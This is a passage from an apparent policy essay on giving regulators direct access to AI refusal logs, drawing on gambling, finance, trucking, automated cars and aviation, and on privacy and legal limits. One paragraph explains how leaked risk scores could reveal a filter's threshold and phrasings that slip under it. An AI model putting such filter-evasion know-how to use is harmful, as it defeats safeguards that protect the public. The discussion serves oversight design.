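The regulator's computers then fetch the files over a secure connection. Under the Kansspelautoriteit's *Specifications for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023), neither the company nor the regulator may alter a file once it is in the databank. A company that finds a mistake adds a replacement or a cancellation, and the original stays for at least twelve months. If the company closes the databank for planned maintenance, it has to give five days' notice, keep collecting data, and add that data in the right order afterwards.

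This is nearly full direct access. The data model determines what the company must supply, and because the regulator downloads everything, the company doesn't learn which games or players interest the regulator. However, players appear under pseudonyms, so the regulator has to ask the company for a name and give a reason. The 30-minute delay also leaves some room for tampering.

The regulator enforces the scheme through licensing. To get a licence, an applicant has to pass a test of the connection between its databank and the regulator's systems. The Kansspelautoriteit's *2023 aan de hand van wettelijke opdrachten*, part of its annual report, records that nine applicants withdrew that year after failing to finish the test in time. The regulator rejected two more for serious faults, mainly in their databanks, and granted four licences.

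### What went wrong at Holland Casino

Holland Casino, a state-controlled company, received its licence just before the Dutch market opened in October 2021. By early December the regulator had noticed that some of the data was wrong, including players' spending limits. It asked for corrections, and the company passed the request to a subcontractor. The subcontractor replied that it couldn't detect the errors because it couldn't see what Holland Casino had put in the databank.

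The problems continued for at least another year and a half. Holland Casino completed only 7 of 16 tasks in a September 2022 test, according to a decision published in October 2023 (Kansspelautoriteit, 2023). In a two-week trial in January 2023, its data failed on 6 of 8 points, and it fixed only 6 of the 23 faults that the regulator reported during the trial. The company broke the chain of files twice, and the regulator couldn't process any of its data for several days.

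Some records described events that almost certainly never happened. During a check in May 2023, the regulator found records of deposits and payouts made at exactly the same moment, transactions on accounts whose owners had not finished registering, and spending limits that took effect before players asked for them. It also couldn't tell whether some stakes and winnings came from casino games or from bets.

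Holland Casino sent too much data as well as too little. It repeatedly replaced large numbers of records, so the regulator had to process the same information more than once. The regulator concluded that these problems had seriously hindered its supervision. It considered suspending the licence but instead ordered the company to correct the databank within six weeks, partly because the company had been willing to cooperate.

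Holland Casino disputed much of this, saying that it had fixed every fault by 14 February 2023 and that the regulator's instructions had sometimes been incomplete or ambiguous. The complaint about the instructions is plausible for a new and detailed standard, but the regulator replied that the other licence holders had managed the same update on time. Focus Gaming News' *KSA warns that Holland Casino could face sanctions* later reported that a court in The Hague had told the company to respect the order, and that the regulator still considered the databank inadequate.

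The regulator found the faults within about ten weeks because it was reading Holland Casino's records itself. A quarterly letter from the company would probably not have mentioned limits that began before anyone had requested them. But reading the records didn't fix the faults, and the regulator spent much of its time acting as the company's technical support. The company kept taking bets while this went on.

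Focus Gaming News' *Dutch regulator intensifies supervision of gaming operators’ control databases* reported that automated checks had found possible shortcomings at every active licence holder. According to SBC News' *KSA* (2025), a review in July 2025 found faults at several companies. A follow-up in October confirmed that the companies had corrected them, though the regulator said a few still needed attention. By then, the data model had reached version 1.11.

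The Kansspelautoriteit had to write its own software to check and process the files before it could use the data. It now uses the databanks for its reports on the Dutch market, in which it calls the data detailed and reliable but notes that they cover only legal companies. This is good evidence that an authority can collect and use records on this scale, but it doesn't show that fewer people develop gambling problems as a result.

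### The French archiving vault

France's 2010 gambling law requires the exchanges between a player and a gambling company to pass through an archiving system in mainland France. A program called a *capteur* (sensor) records them in transit and sends them to a secure store called a *coffre-fort* (vault).

A Dutch company copies records out of its own gambling system, so the databank lacks anything that system failed to record. The French sensor sits between the player and the gambling system, so it can record an exchange that the system later loses or mislabels. It works like the gateway that would count the image service's requests, but it also stores the contents of each exchange.

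Because the company still installs and runs the equipment, the regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), requires certification. ANJ's *Décision 2023-214* (2023) sets the technical requirements for operators' systems, and its *Décision n° 2025-180* (2025) replaced the 2022 certification rules. According to an ANJ list of requirements, certifiers check where the company hosts the archive, how the sensor works and whether the vault has a security certificate. They grade each failure by severity. An older technical file, ANJ (2019), also provides for officials to seize the vault's data on site.

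These documents describe the design but not how often sensors fail or what officials have found in the vaults, so the French example is more useful for designing such a system than for judging its results. The design's obvious weak point is any route between player and company that bypasses the sensor. An AI provider has many such routes, because the same model may answer requests through an app, a programming interface and another company's cloud.

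### Swaps and the repositories that hold them

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. During the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators couldn't see who owed what to whom under these contracts. In 2010, Congress therefore required firms to report their swaps to *swap data repositories*, companies that collect the details of these trades.

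The repository, rather than the trading firm, therefore holds the regulator's copy of the swap data. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC's) *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020), the law requires each repository to give the CFTC, which regulates most swaps, "direct electronic access". The 2019 edition of CFTC's *Section 49.17* defined this as web-based access to real-time data and scheduled transfers to the CFTC's computers. Officials could look up a single trade on a screen and analyse the whole market from the transferred files.

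The system worked badly in its first years. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said the data was unusable in its existing form. Although the CFTC had direct access to the records, his staff could not find the trades of the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose enormous positions had lost the bank about $6 billion the year before. The search failed because firms had filled in the fields in different ways. Improving the quality of the data was a main purpose of the 2020 rules.

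Swap records are easier for officials to access and check than records of refusals. CFTC (2020) counted three repositories, so officials needed only three connections to see trades from a very large number of firms. The law also requires repositories to confirm the data with both parties to a swap, and each party could lose money if the other misreports the contract. The other party to a refusal is a user who often doesn't know why the system refused her and has no copy of the record.

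### Brokers and the outside party with a key

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep records of their business, including their messages. For many years, a broker that kept these records electronically had to let an outside firm access and download them. The firm promised in writing to the body that supervised the broker that it would give regulators access.

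Regulators normally asked the broker for records and turned to the outside firm if the broker had collapsed or refused to cooperate. They therefore didn't have direct access in daily use, but a broker couldn't lock them out by itself.

In October 2022 the SEC amended its rule to let a broker name one of its own senior executives to make the promise instead of an outside firm. The executive can appoint up to three specialists to help, and brokers may still use an outside firm, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*. The amendment took effect on 3 January 2023, and brokers had to comply from 3 May, according to the *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments Chart* from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body.

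The law firm Davis Polk reports that many brokers had worried about security. An outside firm that can download all of a broker's records gives thieves another place to break in. The concern is reasonable, and it would be stronger for refusal records, which may contain dangerous requests as well as private ones.

The SEC did give up some assurance of access, though, because an executive who has helped hide something can't be relied on to produce the records of it. Personal responsibility should make the executive careful, but her promise is least reliable at the firms where regulators most need it. An AI law with a similar backup arrangement could address the security concern differently, by letting the outside party store encrypted copies that only the authority can open. The Dutch system already encrypts records to the regulator's key.

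The old rule required brokers to keep records in storage that nobody could overwrite. Under the amendment, they may instead keep an *audit trail*, a history of every change from which a reader can reconstruct the original (Mayer Brown, 2022). An audit trail suits refusal records well because it lets an employee correct a mislabelled refusal while keeping the first label visible.

This protection doesn't cover messages that never enter the system. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its staff, including managers, had discussed business on personal phones and through WhatsApp, and the firm had not kept the messages. Its official archives may have been in perfect order. Many other firms later paid fines for the same thing.

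### Truck drivers' hours

Truck drivers used to record their own hours on paper, and many cheated. Since December 2017, most American long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The haulage company keeps the records for six months. When a roadside inspector asks for the records, the driver sends them to the inspector's system or shows the screen.

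The driver and the company can propose corrections, but the device keeps the original entry, much like a broker's audit trail. Nobody can reclassify recorded driving time as rest.

Manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices for trucks, which has been a weakness. The federal agency in charge has had to remove many devices from its public list of registered devices because they did not meet its standard, sometimes after truckers had bought them. A regulator that let AI companies certify their own logging software could face the same problem.

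The devices also show that good records don't guarantee a good result. A 2021 article by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared haulage companies before and after the rule. Drivers complied with the limits on their hours much more often, but small companies, which the rule affected most, did not have fewer accidents relative to large ones. Their drivers seem to have made up for lost time by speeding. If an authority watched only refusals, an AI company might similarly improve its record on refusals and let something else get worse.

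European inspectors have stronger access through the *tachograph*, a recorder that EU law requires in most heavy lorries. Inspectors carry a card that lets them read and download the recorder's data, so the driver cannot choose what they see. On newer lorries, they can also read a few warning signs by radio as the vehicle drives past, such as a break in the power supply or a sensor fault, and use them to decide which lorries to stop. EU law forbids automatic fines based on these signals.

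Some drivers defeated older tachographs by putting a magnet on the sensor that detects movement, so the recorder showed a parked lorry while it was travelling at 80 km/h. The log was intact and its signature was valid. Newer models compare the sensor's readings with satellite positions and produce a warning when the two disagree about whether the lorry is moving. The authorities needed a second source of evidence, just as a regulator of AI would need a gateway or secret tests.

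### Automated cars and the counting of disengagements

The closest existing match to a halt record is in cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. Each such car must carry a data storage system that records certain events, several of which have counterparts in AI agents.

| Event the car must record | What happens | Similar event in an AI agent |
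|---|---|---|
| Transition demand | The system asks the driver to take over | The agent pauses and asks a person to decide |
| Driver override | The driver takes control by steering, braking or accelerating | A user stops the agent |
| Emergency manoeuvre | The car acts to avoid an imminent crash | A control halts an action already under way |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | The car brings itself to a stop, for example because the driver has not responded | The paused task lapses because nobody answers |
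| Severe system failure | A fault prevents normal operation | A safety filter crashes and blocks everything |

An entry shows the type of event, the time to about the nearest second, the software version and, where appropriate, a reason. For a transition demand, the reason might be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or the driver's unfastened seat belt. The fixed list makes entries from different manufacturers comparable. Kamimura's draft for AI refusals does not ensure this because it makes reasons optional.

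However, the entries don't include images from the car's cameras, so an investigator can establish that the car requested help at 10:02:14 but not whether it should have done so sooner. The car may also overwrite its oldest entries when the memory is full. Under the regulation, national law determines who may read the data. Germany, for example, lets the authorities that punish traffic offences obtain data on whether the driver or the system was in control, and generally requires the data to be deleted after six months, or three years if there was an accident.

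California, by contrast, had companies do the counting. For years, a company that tested self-driving cars there with a driver on board had to report its *disengagements* annually, meaning the times when the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. Newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

In 2018 the Chinese company Baidu reported about one disengagement every 206 miles. The next year it reported six in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050, a better rate than Waymo's. It is hard to believe that the technology improved 88-fold in one year. Baidu may have improved a great deal, but it could also have chosen easier roads or counted disengagements differently, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

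Waymo and Cruise, which did well in the tables, also criticised the measure. Each company decided for itself whether safety had required the driver to take over. Drivers who intervened early out of caution made their employer look worse, so the count gave companies a reason to discourage caution. The count also left out companies whose systems fell outside the rules. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for several years because it classed its software as driver assistance.

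In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual disengagement count with reports on more specific events, such as system failures and vehicles that get stuck. More specific definitions should help, but the companies would still write the reports, and Cruise had already left a lot out of its reports. A published refusal rate would have the same faults as a disengagement count.

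### Why airlines keep their own flight data

Aviation offers the best argument against direct access. Many American airlines collect data from ordinary flights and search it for signs of trouble, such as an approach that was too fast or a landing that was too hard. The airlines keep the detailed data and give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) combined figures that don't identify the crew.

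A 2001 FAA rule bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A trusted person, often from the pilots' union, can contact the crew of a worrying flight to ask what happened. Other airline staff see the data without names.

Supporters argue that protecting pilots and airlines from penalties produces more safety information. Pilots who expected a penalty for every fast approach would oppose the programme, and airlines that expected fines would have a reason not to look for problems. With protection, an airline can discover that forty crews had trouble with the same runway and ask for a change to the approach. The FAA would probably never learn this from forty separate penalties, since each crew would say as little as possible.

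The argument is convincing, although nobody can measure exactly how much these programmes improved safety. Flying in the United States became much safer as they spread, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved in the same period. The programmes are voluntary in the United States, whereas the EU requires large airlines to monitor flight data and also protects crews, so mandatory programmes can include such protection too.

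After a serious accident, an airline must preserve the flight recorders for the National Transportation Safety Board, which takes them and reads them in its own laboratory. Aviation combines this direct access after accidents with protected monitoring of ordinary flights.

AI companies could borrow this combination for agents. When an agent pauses thousands of times because nobody has authorised a step, engineers will learn more from the pauses if they can log them without fear that each will become evidence against the company. The aviation rule limits both how much data the FAA sees and how the FAA uses it, but the limit on use doesn't depend on the limit on access. An authority could read honestly recorded near-misses and still promise not to penalise them.

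The approach suits wrongful refusals less well. An airline has strong reasons of its own to study its flight data, because a crash kills its passengers and crew and may destroy the company. When a chatbot wrongly refuses to help a chemistry student, the student suffers most of the harm and the company may never notice. The authority can't rely on a promise of no punishment to make the company look for these refusals.

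### What would carry over to AI refusals

The fixed formats only partly suit records of refused and halted AI actions. A regulator can require a standard entry for the time, component, rule and outcome, as the Dutch data model and the UN regulation do for their own events. The experience with swaps suggests that the regulator should set this format before asking for access. But a bet's stake, odds and result fit in a table, whereas a refusal depends on the meaning of a request. Officials can check by computer whether a spending limit began before the player asked for it, but not whether a refused cartoon was satire.

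In gambling and finance, regulators can also check operators' records against the movement of money. A casino that left out a thousand deposits would have trouble reconciling its records with its bank accounts, and the Dutch data model requires a daily total of stakes minus winnings for this kind of check. When the image service refuses a picture, there is no payment to check against. The French sensor is therefore a more useful model for refusals than the Dutch databank, but an AI version would also capture answered requests, which would make it far more intrusive.

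Licensing made most of these schemes much easier. The Dutch regulator granted 28 online licences in its first three years and could turn away any company whose databank didn't work. An AI company normally needs no licence to launch a chatbot, so a law would have to set some other condition for being on the market. The number of companies is less of a problem if the authority starts with the providers of the most widely used models, whose classifiers make a large share of the refusals. Thousands of deployers could send their records to a few repositories, as swap traders do.

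The Dutch rules address the problem of scattered logs by keeping a gambling company responsible for its databank even if it hires others to build it. The company's contracts must also allow the regulator to use its investigative powers at the supplier. An AI law could similarly require the employer with the hiring tool to buy only from a model provider that accepts such a term. But a small employer has little power to negotiate with a large provider, which is another reason for the law to bind the provider directly.

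The authority should also expect the records to be poor at first. The Dutch regulator and the CFTC both spent years correcting formats and following up with companies, though the basic events in their industries are simpler than refusals. It would be sensible to begin with a test connection, as the Dutch do, and to use the first year's figures to check the logging rather than to measure how the systems behave.

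Even a well-run scheme covers only the companies in it. Dutch officials know a great deal about legal gambling but have to estimate illegal gambling from other sources. Similarly, people can download some AI models and run them on their own computers, where no provider's classifier screens the requests and nobody else keeps a log. If strict rules pushed users towards those models, the authority's records might show fewer harmful requests while the true number stayed the same.

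## Privacy, secrecy and other objections, and the safeguards that answer them

Direct access would let officials read what people typed in private, and refused requests are probably more sensitive than average. Some come from people planning crimes, but many others come from patients asking about drug doses, teenagers asking about sex, novelists researching poisonings, and people who phrased a request badly. The statute sketched earlier would require all of these requests to be kept for two years and let an authority search them at any time.

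### What a refused request can reveal

A refusal record contains a private request and a label that can look like an accusation. If 5% of the image service's refusals are mislabelled, as in the earlier example, about 1,500 records a day will have the wrong label, and some of those labels will be "terrorism" or "child abuse". A police officer might treat one of these labels as a lead when an engineer would see a classifier error.

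Chat records already reach the police. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* described a Florida woman who faced a criminal charge after Anthropic's system flagged her Claude conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. She had reportedly used Claude like a diary. In that case, someone at the company had to decide to contact the police. If officials could search the records themselves, they could look for suspects without that decision.

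Supporters of direct access can reply that strangers already read these conversations. A proposed class action filed in September 2026 alleges that outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A few trained officials with a legal duty of secrecy might worry users less than a contractor's staff, although a government, unlike a contractor, can arrest or deport people.

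A statute could bar the authority from passing records to the police, immigration officers or tax collectors unless a judge approved an exception for a threat to life. This would remove most of the danger, but a later government could repeal the statute and would then inherit whatever the authority had stored. Users therefore also need limits on what the authority stores.

### Pseudonyms and guessable hashes

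Replacing names with pseudonyms is the obvious first step. Kamimura recommends doing this for refusal records and keeping the list that links pseudonyms to real people separately, under its own access controls. Reviewers rarely need to know who a user is, and with pseudonyms they can still count users as well as refusals.

A pseudonym that links a person's requests also helps a reader identify the person. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users with their names removed, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI (2025) cited this example in a court filing. The image service could make identifying people harder by giving each user a new pseudonym every week, but this would also hide anyone who spread fifty attempts over a year.

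Times and session numbers can identify people too. If a reader of the records knows that a colleague complained online at 10:04 that the AI had refused his request for a picture, she can look for refusals just before then and use the session number to find everything else he asked for that morning.

Storing hashes in place of prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a thief with a copy of the log can test guesses against it. Suppose he wants to know whose nude pictures people tried to make. Combining 200 common wordings with 500,000 names gives him 100 million guesses. A good graphics card can calculate more than ten billion hashes a second, so it would test them all in about a hundredth of a second.

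Long prompts are much harder to recover from their hashes. Ten words chosen at random from a list of a thousand allow 10³⁰ combinations, and the same card would need about three trillion years to try them all. Real prompts are easier to guess because people don't choose words at random, and the shortest and most predictable prompts may be the most embarrassing. A hashed email address is just as easy to recover for anyone with a list of addresses, so it makes a poor pseudonym.

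A better method is to add a long random number, called a *salt*, to each prompt before hashing it, and to store the salt with the prompt, away from the log. A thief with only the log can't test guesses, because he would have to guess the salt as well. An official who lawfully opens the prompt gets the salt with it and can still check that nobody changed the text. But a cartoonist who kept her exact wording could no longer find her own refusal by hashing it, so whoever holds the salts would have to search on her behalf.

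### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case has tested de-identification of chatbot records on a large scale. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. The privacy problem is much the same as for refusals, although these were ordinary conversations and the readers would be opposing lawyers and their experts.

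In autumn 2025 the publishers wanted to see the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered instead to search it for passages that matched the publishers' articles and hand over the conversations containing them. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, was relevant in this way. For the other conversations, OpenAI proposed using classifiers to count kinds of use, so that no outsider would have to read them.

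OpenAI argued that its de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but isn't designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone. A user's account of her finances or immigration status would remain. It also pointed out that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the company compared reading a whole conversation to eavesdropping on an entire one rather than hearing a five-second fragment.

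Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chat logs. She accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere. But OpenAI had already reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million and was removing identities. A court order also restricted what the recipients could do with the material. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that he also rejected the argument about users' privacy.

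By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log. She called it "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and redact less heavily, according to MLex's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

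OpenAI considered one version of the conversations too revealing, and the judge considered another version of the same conversations unusable. A level of de-identification between the two may suit a copyright case, where the publishers are looking for their own sentences. It works less well for refusals, because a reviewer often has to see details such as the illness or the politician's name to judge whether the refusal was right. De-identification is worth doing, but it can't be the main protection for refused prompts.

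The company also chose how heavily to redact, which gave it the editing power that direct access is supposed to remove. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it already had 78 million de-identified conversations and had searched logs for their articles while telling the court that it couldn't (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The Times' lead lawyer, quoted by Brittain, accused OpenAI of calling such searches invasive while concealing that it had done them. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company denied misrepresenting its abilities or breaking an order to preserve the logs.

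OpenAI's privacy argument can be right even if the publishers' allegations are true. A company can care about its users' privacy and also find it a convenient reason to withhold evidence. If an independent custodian redacted the records, nobody would need to settle which motive was stronger.

In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing logs from before and after such a filter could show what it stops, and a regulator would want to learn the same thing from refusal records.

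### Sealed prompts and short retention

Officials could learn a great deal without reading most prompts. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record, because a full trace can expose sensitive data while a summary can leave out the evidence. For refusals, the authority could freely search structured fields such as the time, component, rule and outcome. An independent custodian would hold the encrypted prompts. The list of real names would be kept separately from both, and only a judge could open it.

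A judge should approve the plan for sampling prompts once a year and consider each request to identify a person separately. The custodian would draw the random sample and release only those prompts. Supporters of strong privacy would like a court order for every prompt, but a reviewer who reads 1,000 refusals a week would then need 52,000 orders a year, and the judge would soon be signing them without reading them.

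The service produces 210,000 refusals a week, so under this plan a user with a single refusal would have about a 1 in 210 chance that an official reads it. The arrangement is still direct access because the custodian works for neither side and the owner can't influence the sample. Some people put their own names in prompts. Software can hide most of these names from the official, who could ask to see a hidden passage if she needs it.

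The custodian could also delete prompts sooner than the rest of the record, perhaps after 90 days, while keeping the structured fields for two years. Prompts in a sample or an open investigation would be kept longer. Deletion is awkward in an append-only log, so Kamimura recommends *crypto-shredding*. The custodian encrypts each person's data with a separate key and later destroys the key. The log remains intact, but nobody can read that person's data.

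Some complaints will arrive too late for the authority to find out what triggered the filter, though it could still find out which rule the filter applied.

A court can also override a short retention period. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and data from paying business customers that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. People who had relied on deletion had no say in the order. A statute on refusal records should therefore specify who may order the custodian to keep prompts for longer, and prevent private litigants from using the custodian's store as a source of evidence.

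### Data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would bind both the company that sends refusal records and the authority that reads them. An authority may process personal data for a public task assigned by law, but only as much as the task requires. Stricter rules protect information about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to data that reveals such information indirectly, in a Lithuanian case about publishing the name of an official's partner. Nobody can pick out the prompts that reveal such information without examining them all, so an authority would probably have to treat the whole store as sensitive.

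Any limit on privacy must also satisfy the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It must have a clear basis in law and be *proportionate*, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would serve that aim as well, and the benefit justifies the intrusion. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The directive covered people with no link to crime and set few limits on who could see the data. Unlike those records, which showed who had contacted whom, refused prompts show what people wrote.

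A 2022 case from Latvia is closer to direct access. The tax office wanted continuing access to data about people who advertised cars on a website. The court did not rule this out, but it required the data to be necessary for a specific purpose and the collection to last no longer than strictly necessary.

A regulator that copied every refused prompt to its own computers would have trouble with the second part of the proportionality test. A weekly sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the error rate, so a court would ask why the regulator needs to read the other 209,000. The regulator could answer that the company might alter the rest, which is a good reason for a custodian to hold encrypted copies but not for officials to read them all.

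Pseudonyms may help more in law than in practice. In a 2025 case involving the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymous data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A university team studying refusals might benefit from this ruling, but an authority that can ask a judge for a user's name probably couldn't.

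### American limits

The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, forbids companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with some exceptions. It also restricts what other customer records they can give to a government. Officials who want the contents normally need a warrant, and a civil regulator generally can't get one.

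It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Someone who types a prompt is arguably writing to the company itself, not using it to carry a message to someone else as with email, and the Act lets recipients consent to disclosure. The rules on remote computing cover contents only if the company has no right to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing. Those rules might therefore not cover chats that a company uses to train its models, but they might cover a bank's chats with the same company if the bank's contract forbids training, which would give the bank better legal protection than ordinary users.

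Congress could create an exception for refusal records with suitable safeguards, but California and New York couldn't, because federal law overrides state law. A state scheme would be legally safer if it started with structured fields that identify nobody.

The company is also protected from unreasonable searches by the Fourth Amendment, but the Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned police inspections of a car junkyard, the court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion well enough to substitute for a warrant.

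*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a business outside those industries. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The court struck down the requirement five to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It said it had recognised only liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards as closely regulated industries.

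In 2016 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule requiring electronic logging devices in trucks. It reasoned that even if the devices amounted to a search, the search was reasonable because the government has long regulated trucking closely. The devices record a truck's location only approximately, and Congress limited the government's use of the data to enforcing safety rules.

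At present, AI looks more like hotels than trucking. It has few binding federal rules, no licence and no history of inspections, and a prompt reveals more than an approximate location. Regulators also face a discouraging 2019 ruling, in which a federal judge blocked a New York City law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data about their hosts every month. The judge found that the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment, partly because it demanded so much data without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

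A statute could address *Patel* by letting the company challenge the scheme before a judge when the authority first connects to the log and whenever it widens its access. The judge would review the categories of data and the limits on searches, so the company wouldn't learn the terms of individual searches. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI records. Users might have their own rights, since the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's phone location history from the phone company.

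### Trade secrets and theft

A log of refusals shows what a company's filters block. Suppose the image service's log includes risk scores, and one wording of a dangerous request scored 0.91 and was refused, while a slightly different wording scored 0.89 and was answered. A thief with a few thousand such pairs could work out the threshold and learn which phrases keep a request below it. A competitor could use the same pairs to copy the filter.

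An attacker can already learn some of this by opening an account and experimenting, so the log would help them most where experimenting is difficult. Filters against biological weapons are one example, because a company may ban an account after a few attempts. Officials could restrict those prompts to a small group of cleared specialists and hide exact scores from everyone else.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. These duties are a reasonable answer to a company's fear that an official will publish its filter rules or show them to a competitor, but they can't stop a hacker. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for filing company reports and read earnings figures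 before they were published. Traders used the figures to make at least $4.1 million.

A secure reading room reduces this risk by letting officials work on the records without taking copies away. The authority or the custodian should run the room, not the owner. In the Times case, OpenAI set up a "sandbox" in San Francisco where the publishers could inspect its training data on laptops it provided. According to the News Plaintiffs, they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, OpenAI shut down searches that were under way, and its engineers later erased programs and search results on one machine. Even if these were all accidents, an owner that runs the room can interrupt the work and may be able to see what the visitors search for.

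The custodian shouldn't be able to read the store alone either. Secret sharing can split the key to the prompts into three parts, held by the custodian, the authority and a court. Any two of them can rebuild the key, but one alone learns nothing about it, so a thief would have to break into two institutions. This doesn't protect prompts that officials have already opened, and if two of the institutions lose their parts, nobody can open the store again.

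### How companies might respond

A company that expects its records to be used against it has a reason to keep fewer of them. A penalty for missing records works only if the company can expect to pay more for a missing record than for an embarrassing one. Suppose each record of a wrongful refusal costs the company €100 on average in fines and corrections, and the regulator detects one missing record in four. A €200 fine for each detected missing record has an expected cost of only €50, so the company saves money by losing the record. The fine would have to exceed €400 to make keeping the record cheaper.

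The regulator could also count every missing record of a refusal on a subject under investigation as a wrongful refusal until the company shows otherwise. Similarly, the News Plaintiffs want the court to find that OpenAI's logs would have shown substantial copying of their articles. Treating missing records this way would be unfair to a company whose software drops records under heavy load, so the rule should be more lenient if the company reports the loss promptly and the missing records follow no pattern.

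A company can also comply with the wording of the rule and still record fewer refusals by training its model to give vague, useless answers to requests it used to decline. In 2025, OpenAI began training models to give partial, safe answers instead of flat refusals. This can be better for users, but it also reduces the number of logged refusals without necessarily giving anyone more of what they asked for. An oversight body would have to sample answered requests to tell whether the answers were useful.

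Penalties push companies to record events, but they also make employees careful about what they write, and engineers may stop writing notes that could lead to a fine. Airlines obtain candid flight data partly because regulators promise not to punish most of what it shows. An AI law could similarly bar the authority from fining a company for a mistake that the company recorded accurately and corrected within, say, 30 days, unless the mistake was deliberate or caused serious harm.

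Such a promise should protect the record while leaving the conduct itself open to investigation. Otherwise a company could gain immunity for any bad practice by logging it. If the cartoonist has kept her own evidence of a wrongful refusal, the authority should be able to act on it. It will sometimes be hard to tell whether the authority would have noticed the problem without the protected record, and companies' lawyers will argue about it.

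The company might also change which requests it refuses in order to please whoever reads the records. Suppose it tightens the image filter so that it blocks 5,000 more pictures a day, 100 of which would have been harmful. An official who fears a scandal will be glad about those 100. The other 4,900 would have been lawful, and most of the people who asked for them won't complain. The records would show what had happened, but a safety regulator has little reason to object, so a body responsible for free expression should be able to read the records too.

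### Who checks the authority

An authority with a private connection to millions of refused requests needs supervision, especially if the company can't see its searches. A second log can provide this by recording who made each search, when and why, the search terms, and how many prompts the official opened. A data protection authority or a court would hold this log, and the company would have no access to it. The methods for detecting changes to refusal records would protect this log equally well.

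American experience suggests that such logs are useful. The FBI can search a large database of foreigners' communications that the intelligence agencies collect abroad, and the database includes many Americans' messages. In 2023 the government released a court opinion describing hundreds of thousands of improper searches, including searches for protesters and for donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department officials had found many of them by reviewing logs of FBI staff's searches. The FBI tightened its rules, and the number of searches for Americans fell sharply. But the logs didn't prevent the abuse, and the public learned of it long afterwards.

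Refusal searches would be much easier to supervise because there would be far fewer of them. If three reviewers each made 40 searches a week, an outside inspector could read all 120 in an afternoon. The inspector should publish the totals and any serious breach. The authority should tell users that it has identified them once doing so would no longer harm an investigation.

Query logs help less against *capture*, which is when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. One example is the New York Federal Reserve, whose staff inside banks inspired proposals for AI. In 2009 an internal review led by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Five years later, secret recordings by a former examiner, Carmen Segarra, appeared to show the same problem at Goldman Sachs. These officials had excellent access to information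 but used it poorly. Letting several bodies read the refusal records and regularly moving staff between companies would help, since one reader might take seriously a finding that another ignored.

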